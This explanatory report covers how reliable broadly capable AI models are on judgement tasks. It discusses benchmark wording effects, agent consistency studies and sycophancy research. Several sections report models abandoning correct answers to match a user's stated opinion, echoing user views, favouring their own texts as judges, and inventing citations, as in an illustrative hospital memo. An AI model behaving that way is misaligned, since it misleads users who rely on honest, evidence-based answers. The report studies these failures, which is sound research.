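# How dependable broadly capable AI systems are on tasks that need judgement

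## What a judgement task asks for that a factual question does not

General-purpose AI systems are programs that carry out many kinds of task. The most familiar are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer written requests. People ask them for facts and also for advice, such as whether a contract is safe to sign, which of two treatments suits a patient, or whether an organisation should buy a piece of equipment. Such advice calls for judgement, and a model may give it badly even though it was trained on more text than any adviser could read in a lifetime.

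A language model writes its answer by repeatedly computing, from the text so far, a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, then picking one and adding it. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts passages from a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make later predictions slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes the wide range of tasks these systems can do to the size and diversity of their training data. Law reports, chemistry textbooks and program code all shape the same weights, so one model can answer questions about any of them. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and many recent systems generate intermediate steps before giving a final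 answer. Leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine.

An exam pass reflects a mix of abilities, and in practice someone can have some of them without the others. Doctors estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, using a rule called the CHADS2 score. It assigns one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. Reciting the rule takes knowledge, while applying it to an 80-year-old with high blood pressure and none of the other conditions takes reasoning from given facts. The patient gets one point for age and one for blood pressure, so the risk is high. Now suppose that the patient is 60 and has high blood pressure, but no heart failure and no earlier stroke or mini-stroke, and that nobody has tested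 her for diabetes. Her total is either one or two. Somebody has to use judgement to decide whether to order the test, whether to treat her in the meantime, and how much risk to accept while waiting, because the rule does not cover those decisions.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step towards such a decision, which is to notice whether the available facts settle the case. It covered 16 clinical scoring rules and eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested each model only on rules it had explained correctly. With every fact supplied, the models were right in 93 to 100% of cases. When a missing fact could change the result, the right answer was "unable to determine", but under the plainest instructions the models gave it in only 11 to 64% of those cases. When asked to reason step by step, they still made 125 errors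 across all the cases, and in 102 of these the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item. The set has only 94 cases, and newer models may do better. But lack of knowledge cannot explain the drop, and the task was easier than most real judgement because each case had a provably correct answer.

In a judgement task proper, somebody must weigh incomplete or conflicting considerations to reach a conclusion that nobody can simply look up.

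### Breadth and dependability

*Breadth* is the range of subjects and question types on which a system can succeed at least some of the time. *Dependability* is how far a given user, in given conditions, can count on the system's next answer. An exam result is good evidence of breadth but much weaker evidence of dependability, because dependability involves the user as well as the system.

Software engineers have long studied this property under the name of reliability, and Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that their approach carries over to language models. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring procedure. A benchmark score summarises how a model behaved on those tasks, whereas a reliability claim is about the probability that the service will do what its user requires, without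 failure, under stated conditions. A high score does not by itself support such a claim.

What connects them is the operational profile, a description of which demands a user makes and how often. In the simplest case, where a program always responds to the same demand in the same way, the probability of failure on the next demand is

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is the probability that this user makes demand x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The program determines F and the user determines P. Two people can therefore run identical software and meet very different failure rates. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. On a plain weighted average, a user who brings nine questions of the easier sort for every one of the harder can expect about 87%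 right answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. Neither number appears on a leaderboard.

A test can be excellent at finding faults and still give little idea of how often users will run into them. A driving instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes wrong, while an examiner follows a protocol that imitates ordinary driving. Zhao considers many benchmarks closer to the lesson than to the exam, because their makers choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses. A classic study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults would each appear, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that strikes every five years would prevent 0.2. The same idea is behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026),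 which measures consistency and predictability separately from average success.

Zhao illustrates a proper claim with a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The company will accept the model only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong guidance. The tests suggest a rate of 1.8%, but allowing for uncertainty it could be as high as 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. The figures are hypothetical, and Zhao presents the scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated from end to end.

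Judgement tasks pose a harder problem, because somebody must decide what counts as a failure before anyone can count failures. A wrong figure on a bill is easy to recognise, but where competent specialists disagree, the procedure for recognising failure can itself be disputed. Zhao therefore separates the failure from the verdict of whoever judges it. This leaves open what makes a judgement good, and there are two quite different views on that.

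### Reckoning and judgment

The late Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, held that current kinds of AI systems do not judge at all. In the abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Judgment is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it must suit the situation in which it is used.

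In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2019), Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. A reckoning system works on representations, such as words, numbers and pixels, while a being with judgment also requires them to match the world. If Smith had seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would have looked for a mistake, suspecting that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because cups do not do that. Smith argued that this requires a thinker to care whether it is right and to have something at stake. He also observed that we leave children in the care of adults because a child can do everything she was told and still let a catastrophe happen, since no list of instructions can cover everything that turns out to matter.

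Smith wrote this before ChatGPT existed. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that it also applies to language models, because she thinks they have no self for which anything could be at stake. She recalls Smith's fears that people would rely on reckoning in situations that demand judgment, and that, dazzled by reckoning, they would come to expect only reckoning of one another. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents a more recent version of the position. Its central claim is that with language models, plausible wording replaces evaluation, so readers feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it.

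Some experimental evidence points the same way, though less firmly than its interpreters suggest. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people evaluate. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, people judging reliability used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology. This difference in method does not show that the models' verdicts were worse, and emotional criteria are themselves an imperfect standard. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), expert panels found that answers fell short of "practical wisdom" although they mentioned the relevant considerations and cited appropriate literature. The panels' verdict is a finding about the answers, but the accompanying explanation,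 that practical wisdom comes from lived experience which no amount of text can replace, is a philosophical claim that a benchmark cannot establish.

On the opposing view, judgement is whatever performance on judgement tasks measures. If a system's recommendations hold up as well as a good professional's on the cases its user actually has, it judges well, and the user doesn't need to know anything about its commitment or caring. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did not state the view this strongly, but he supplied much of the support for it. In an interview with UBS, he compared judgement to measurement because it assigns a value on a scale, such as a probability or a prison sentence, under uncertainty. Its errors have two parts, bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter between judgements of the same case. When researchers gave the same case to 208 American federal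 judges, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by about four years on average. Kahneman called the result a lottery for the defendant, even though the judges were capable of everything on Smith's list.

His approach also makes failure easier to recognise. An auditor can measure noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving several judges the same case. The same test can't measure bias, because the judges can agree and all be wrong.

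Pamuk's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) criticises Smith on different grounds, arguing that his ideal is too demanding to give clear guidance on when to use AI. People also fall short of that ideal, so anyone choosing between a person and a machine needs to know how often each makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

The performance view is more useful for that practical question, because users can act on failure rates but not on the absence of existential commitment. Smith's distinction is still useful as a prediction, since it suggests that failures will be concentrated in requests that leave out something an adviser with a stake in the outcome would have asked about. Tests can check this only if they don't supply every relevant fact in advance, as test designers tend to do.

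### An invented example: the hospital memo

In this invented example, a hospital manager asks a language model for a memo on whether to buy a screening test, which looks for a disease in people without symptoms. The manager says that the board favours buying it but doesn't say how common the disease is among the people the hospital would screen. The model returns a fluent memo in favour of the purchase. The memo cites a clinical trial that does not exist, gives the test's specificity as 95% on page 2 and 85% on page 6, and claims 95% confidence in its recommendation. A reviewer has ten minutes to check it.

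Sensitivity and specificity are the usual measures of such a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags. If 100 people have it and the test flags 90 of them, the sensitivity is 90% and the test has missed ten. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. If 1,000 people don't have it and the test clears 900 of them, the specificity is 90% and the other 100 get false alarms. Lowering the threshold for a positive result usually catches more people who have the disease but also causes more false alarms.

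Anyone can look up these definitions, and a language model will explain them well. Deciding whether this hospital should buy is a judgement task. The board has to weigh earlier diagnoses against false alarms, follow-up examinations and money that another department could use, and a different hospital might reasonably decide otherwise. A model with broad enough knowledge can write competently about each of these subjects.

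| In the hospital case | Term | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The manager mentions that the board favours buying | Framing: what the request adds to the question, such as an opinion, a premise or a hoped-for answer | How the way a question is put changes the answer |
| The manager omits how common the disease is | Missed context: a fact that would change the answer and that the system did not receive, ask for or use | Information the system was not given or did not use |
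| The memo cites a trial that does not exist | Fabricated source: a cited work, case or quotation that does not exist | Invented sources and sources that do not support the claim |
| Specificity is 95% on page 2 and 85% on page 6 | Internal contradiction: two statements in one output that cannot both be true | Contradictions the system does not notice in its own work |
| The memo claims 95% confidence | Calibration: agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right | Stated confidence and the decision not to answer |
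| The reviewer has ten minutes | Review: a person's check of an output before anyone uses it | What human review catches and what it misses |

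## Whether wider competence makes answers steadier

A hospital manager who asks an AI system for a memo on a purchase could word the request in many ways, and a colleague would probably word it differently. If the recommendation changed with the wording, the purchase would depend on who happened to write the request. Each wording of the same question is called a *formulation*. Most benchmarks contain only one formulation of each question, so a score cannot show whether a model that answered correctly would also have done so with a different one. To find out, researchers have to ask each question in several formulations.

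### Two systems that both average 80%

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the *accessibility* of a question as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. If a model gets seven out of ten wordings right, the question's accessibility is 0.7. The model's mean accessibility is the average over all the questions in a benchmark, which equals its chance of correctly answering a random question in a random wording.

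Two systems can have the same mean accessibility and behave very differently. Suppose that a narrow system always succeeds on 80% of questions, however people word them, and never on the other 20%. A broad system succeeds 80% of the time on every question. Both average 80%. Two further quantities tell them apart. If a is the accessibility of a question and a user tries k independently chosen wordings of it, then

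Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of aᵏ

where the average runs over all questions. Access@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that all of them do. For the narrow system, a is 1 on 80% of the questions and 0 on the rest, so both quantities stay at 80% however often the user asks. For the broad system, Reliable@5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while Access@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or nearly 100%.

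Faghih and colleagues also write mean accessibility, the average of a, as the product of two factors, repeatability and effective breadth. Repeatability is the average of a² divided by the average of a. This is the probability that a success recurs when someone rewords the question. Effective breadth is the square of the average of a, divided by the average of a².

| | Narrow system | Broad system |
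|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 80% | 80% |
| Access@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Reliable@5 | 80% | 33% |
| Repeatability | 100% | 80% |
| Effective breadth | 80% | 100% |

A programmer whose test suite rejects faulty code would do better with the broad system, which can keep trying until something passes. The narrow system would be better for someone who must act on the first answer, especially once they know which questions not to give it. Judgement tasks rarely come with a test suite, so a manager with five memos, four in favour of the purchase and one against, would still have to work out which recommendation was right. Reliable@k is therefore usually the more relevant measure for such tasks.

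### What happens when only the wording changes

Rewording a benchmark's questions can change many of a model's answers while barely moving its average score, so the problem is easy to overlook. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded versions of factual questions and mathematics problems. Average accuracy typically shifted by no more than five points, because answers that became wrong were largely offset by others that became right. In the worst cases, however, the answers to 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and 47% of the sets of equivalent wordings drew conflicting answers.

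The same group's larger accessibility study, published in October 2026, tested between 18 and 21 models on each of six benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote candidate rewordings, for instance by reordering clauses or making the tone more formal or casual. The researchers discarded near copies and kept only wordings that other models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs from three of the benchmarks and agreed with this automatic procedure on about 97 to 98% of them. Every question in the final set had at least five valid wordings.

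Faghih and colleagues call a question reliable for a model if the model answered every tested wording correctly, and brittle if it answered only some correctly. Each column of the table gives the median across models, so the columns do not subtract exactly.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
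| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL (correct use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

On GSM8K, the median model scored almost 94% but solved only about 78% of the problems in every wording. SimpleQA has the smallest brittle share because most of these models could not answer most of its questions at all. Results on the original wording were sometimes unrepresentative. On about 15% of the TruthfulQA questions, the median model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most of the other wordings.

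Models pick words by probability, so some of this variation might have nothing to do with wording. To check, the researchers gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. With Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, two answers to the same TruthfulQA wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to two different wordings. Rewording caused more disagreement than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness. A user who tests a model by sending the same prompt five times will therefore tend to overestimate how steady its answers will be when colleagues word the question differently.

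Wording also matters when a buyer compares models. Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by at most two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 62 pairs, or 53%. Reversals between models with such close means are partly a consequence of arithmetic. For example, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean, so when two models have the same mean, a lead in one measure comes with an equal deficit in the other. The size of the gaps is more informative, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 of the pairs.

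But some of those gaps were large. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal mean accessibility, yet GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5. Qwen-3 1.7B could eventually solve more tasks but needed an average of 1.92 attempts for each task it could solve, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-Mini. A company that can check each tool call automatically might reasonably accept the extra attempts.

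Across the whole range of models, the more accurate ones were usually more dependable. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, was between 0.83 and 0.93 for accuracy and the share of reliable questions, so the two rankings put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. A buyer can therefore use the benchmark score to choose between a strong model and a weak one, but it helps much less with models of similar accuracy. Of 164 pairs within three points of each other in accuracy, the more accurate model had the smaller share of reliable questions in 40, although the difference was statistically clear in only 16 of them.

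Larger models in the same family also tended to be steadier. On GSM8K, moving up one size raised average accuracy from 88.0 to 94.6% and the share of questions answered reliably from 67.7 to 81.0%. The reliable share grew faster than accuracy in all ten of these steps. On TruthfulQA, it rose only from 15.5 to 22.5%.

Letting a model generate intermediate steps before it answers had less uniform effects. It helped on mathematics, but on MMLU the six Qwen3 models lost an average of 3.0 points of accuracy and 10.9 points of reliable share. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while the reliable share fell by 4.4, so someone who looked only at the benchmark score would have seen an improvement.

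The models in this study were mostly small or old. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the most recent was GPT-5.4-Mini, so the shares of brittle questions should not be used as estimates for today's leading systems. The questions also had answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong. A model wrote the rewordings, and real users vary their requests more widely, so some questions that counted as reliable would probably prove brittle with more varied wordings.

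Rewording a request can serve as a version of Kahneman's test for noise in judgement tasks. The hospital could submit its request in five equivalent wordings and compare the recommendations. It would have good reason not to rely on any of them if all five differed, but agreement would show only that the model is steady.

### Agents that repeat the same task

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to carry out a task in many steps. Its results can vary even when the wording of the task stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so this evidence comes from models closer to current systems.

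The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers by changing bookings or issuing refunds under the company's rules. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

The team ran each agent on every task five times under identical conditions, turning off randomness in word choice where possible. It then reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. It also asked the agents after each task how confident they were, and used a language model to look for rule violations.

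Outcome consistency, the measure of whether an agent repeats its result, is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task t. A task that the agent completes in all five runs contributes 1. Four successes out of five contribute 0.36, and three contribute 0.04. Five failures also contribute 1, because the formula measures steadiness and ignores whether the steady result is a good one. Over many runs, the narrow system described earlier would score 1 and the broad system 0.36. An early preprint misstated this calculation, and the team corrected it in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

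Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including those that could solve many of the tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carry them out in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more routes to a solution.

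This is the study's most direct evidence against the idea that competence brings steadiness, but it has to be interpreted carefully. A weak model that fails the same hard tasks every time gets a perfect consistency score on them. When a stronger model solves those tasks in some runs, its consistency score is lower, even though its user is better off. Comparisons between models of different strength should therefore consider consistency and accuracy together.

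The team measured robustness by dividing accuracy after a disturbance by accuracy before it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format. Models differed much more in how well they coped with reworded instructions, and the latest ones were generally only modestly better at this. The result agrees with the accessibility study and extends it to newer models, though it is odd that an agent can handle a broken tool well and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

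Predictability has two parts, calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which tasks to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. For a reviewer with limited time, the lack of consistent progress in discrimination matters more than the gain in calibration.

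Some of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark. A wrong answer key penalises an agent that solves the task and is rightly confident. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent when the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

The team reported safety separately from the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Recent models broke the rules much less often. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare.

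Overall reliability, which combines consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest this may be because τ-bench's tasks are more structured. The overall score may also understate progress, since two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models. The study ran only two benchmarks, each with a single set of software around the models. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, the same agent's scores varied substantially between the benchmarks, so neither benchmark's scores can be assumed to apply to other kinds of task.

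### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts that perfect accuracy would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, because a model that is always right is also consistent in every wording and can truthfully claim complete confidence. But it argues that these measures are still needed, because current models remain far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether users can work around their failures. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, users can avoid giving it those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks in every run.

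For a system with mean accessibility m, Reliable@5 must lie between m⁵, where the broad system is, and m, where the narrow system is. With a mean of 80%, Reliable@5 can be anything from 33 to 80%. At 95% the range is 77 to 95%, and at 99% it is only 95 to 99%. The objection therefore becomes more persuasive as accuracy rises, and it is nearly correct for a routine task on which a model is right 99% of the time. The link between accuracy and reliable share in the accessibility study also supports the objection, as do the gains that came with larger models.

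It is hard to know whether a model is close to 99% accurate on a given task. A user who had tested the models in ClinDet-Bench only on cases with every fact supplied would have thought them nearly perfect, and would not have learned how often they went wrong when a fact was missing. Judgement tasks in the full sense often have no agreed answer key. Without one, nobody can calculate a model's accuracy and use it to show that separate consistency checks are no longer needed.

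*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The Princeton team cites it for the point that a highly capable system can be unreliable, but it predates most of the models in their study. The newer evidence is less pessimistic, since overall reliability has risen slightly and the larger models in the accessibility study were usually steadier.

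### How small error rates add up

Long tasks require more dependability than single questions. Suppose an agent has to complete 30 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing all 30 is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With 99% success at each step, it would be about 74%, so a one-point improvement that would look minor on a leaderboard adds 19 points over the whole task. To finish 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% at every step.

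The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the agent fails at every step of 2% of tasks and at no step of the others, it completes 98% of all tasks with the same 98% success rate per step. If no task contains more than one failure, a 2% failure rate over 30 steps spoils 60% of tasks, and the agent completes only 40%. In practice, an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, and an agent may notice a failed step and repair it. The 55% figure illustrates how errors accumulate and is not a forecast for any particular system.

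The same calculation applies to a written judgement. If the hospital memo contained 30 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, there would be a 45% chance of at least one error. A wrong date in the background section would lower the success rate per claim as much as a wrong figure for how common the disease is, but the date would do little harm, while the figure could reverse the recommendation.

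### Which known weaknesses newer models have lost

If greater capability fixes other problems, well-known weaknesses should fade as new models appear, and many have. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results for each finding and counted the finding as expired if a fifth or less of the published effect remained by September 2026. For example, a bias that originally shifted answers by 50 points would count as expired if it shifted them by ten or less.

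By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting the letters in a word, getting arithmetic wrong in bases other than ten, or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. In a 2023 test, 55% of the works cited by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, invented references had also become rare, although some models still produced them.

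UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, citing a report in *Nature*, states that effects lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. A tendency to overcomplicate simple arithmetic disappeared after about a month and a half, while a tendency to disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Queen and Zou published their analysis on a website, and it has not been peer reviewed. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a note on the work by Turner (2026), remarks that months of review would probably have made the results stale. That is a fair defence of the format, but it leaves the figures without an independent check. The choice of findings could also make progress look faster than it is. Developers know about widely cited failures and have good reason to fix them, but they may put less effort into an obscure failure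 that affects only one profession. A finding can also expire on the overall trend while the effect remains strong in individual models, and people keep using older models after better ones appear. A trend across 20 models is a reason to rerun the test on a particular system before deciding whether to trust it.

The studies of wording and consistency measured particular models, and their figures for GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 may already be out of date. But in the retest, weaknesses did not all fade at the same rate, and three grew stronger: models' tendencies to favour their own texts when acting as judges, to match their praise to the user's preference, and to produce supposedly random numbers unevenly. Queen and Zou describe the 11 findings that persisted or grew as mostly matters of preference and judgement.

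That group is small, and it does not represent all the findings on judgement, since seven of the ten about models as judges, reviewers and raters had weakened or expired. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers find it easier to train away mistakes that they can check against a correct answer. A miscounted letter is plainly wrong, whereas a slightly too generous assessment of a user's plan may look like a reasonable opinion.

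## How the way a question is put changes the answer

Rewording a request keeps its content the same, but many requests also include framing, such as the user's opinion or a hint of the answer they hope for. Much of this framing should not affect the answer; the boiling point of a liquid, for example, doesn't depend on what the user guessed. Language models still tend to move towards the user's view, and researchers call this undue agreement *sycophancy*. In Queen and Zou's retest, a related tendency to match praise to the user's preference was one of the few weaknesses that had grown stronger.

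### When the user states an opinion

Researchers measure the effect of a stated opinion by asking a question with and without it and counting the answers that change. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with about 42,600 factual questions and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Every question had a short answer that a program could check. They asked each question alone, then with a correct opinion, then with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X". The shares below are averages over nine topics and all the models.

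| Answer without an opinion | Opinion added | Change counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Answer becomes wrong | 19.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Answer becomes right | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Answer becomes right | 9.6% |
| Right | Right | Answer becomes wrong | 4.5% |

When a user stated a wrong opinion, models abandoned about one in five of their right answers. Deference doesn't explain all of these changes, since models also abandoned 4.5% of the right answers that the user had just endorsed. Opinions had more influence on harder questions. In science and technology, wrong opinions overturned 11% of right answers to the easiest questions and 47% of those to the hardest.

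Average accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the prompt said "we think the answer is X" and then asked "what do we think the answer is?" Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues warn that "we" may change the task, because the model could interpret the prompt as a scenario to continue, in which it has already agreed. It made little difference whether users claimed expertise, said they would evaluate the response, or begged the model not to let them down. Larger models were better at keeping right answers but no better at recovering from their own mistakes.

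Other experiments have produced very different figures. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites one in which models agreed with wrong beliefs phrased as "I believe the answer is X" 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that asking "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon between 10% and 80% of their correct answers. It also points out that a model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held that answer. Two models can therefore give a user's claim the same weight but change their answers at different rates, because one was more confident to begin with.

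### Leading questions and the order of options

Some questions reveal which answer the user hopes for without giving a reason for it. For example, someone naming a cat might ask, "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested such questions on 106 models released over about four years, up to October 2026. The questions covered 20 personal decisions, half of them matters of taste and half more consequential, such as whether to rent or buy a home. The models could reply only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options of each decision so that any preference a model had for one of them would cancel out. The table gives the average share of yes replies.

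| Question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with the alternative named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Older models tended to agree more when the question ended in "right?", and newer ones agreed less. The effect was +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and +7 for Claude 3 Haiku and −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on". Both wordings reveal the same preference, and a general resistance to being led would have shown up in both, so Parikh concludes that the newer models react to the form of the tag question.

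The decisions had no correct answer, and a "no" could be a refusal to choose, so the experiment measures agreement, not whether agreeing was bad advice. The result also depends on which neutral question the leading ones are compared with. The same models look resistant to leading questions when the neutral version is "Should I go with Luna?" and nearly indifferent to them when the neutral version names both options.

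The order in which a request lists the options is also a form of framing. To measure its effect, a tester has to ask the same question again with the order reversed. If a model recommends supplier A in 70% of runs when A comes first and in 50% when A comes second, the order accounts for 20 percentage points. Parikh's experiment cannot isolate this effect because it always listed a decision's two options in the same order. It does show that listing the alternative changes the answers, since doing so lowered the share of yes replies to the neutral question from 48% to 31%.

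### Why training on approval can reward agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example requests with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people pick agreeable answers a little too often, the second model will also score those answers too highly.

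*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process formally. A simplified case shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user's false belief, and that the scoring model prefers an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one in 60% of comparisons. The developers draw two answers at random and keep the winner. Both agree a quarter of the time, and half the time only one does, so the winner agrees with probability

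0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55

If the developers retrain the model to answer like the winners and repeat the procedure, the share of agreeing answers reaches 60% after the second round and about 89% after the tenth. Real training also penalises the model for departing too far from its original behaviour, which limits the effect.

This shows that approval training can produce sycophancy, but not how much of the sycophancy in actual models it explains. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for its source in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They tested whether each copy gave up correct answers under pushback, whether it echoed the user's opinions, and whether it flattered people who asked for personal advice. Training on people's preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four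 of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After training on example answers, the models had already reached at least 92% of their later score.

OLMo 3 echoed 72% of opinions after it had learned to predict text, 80% after training on example answers and 82% after preference training. Surprisingly, the share then rose to 94% during a further stage that rewards answers a program can verify. The models have between three and eight billion weights, and companies with much larger models may train them differently. But developers who look for sycophancy only in preference training could miss most of it.

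### Agreement and proper updating

A model should be willing to change its answer, but how far it moves should depend on how good the new evidence is. Suppose that a model has two possible answers and is 80% sure of A, so its odds on A are 4 to 1. An independent source then says B. If the source is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, the odds should not change. If it is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so the model should stay with A but be only 63% sure of it. If it is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.21 to 1, and the model should switch to B.

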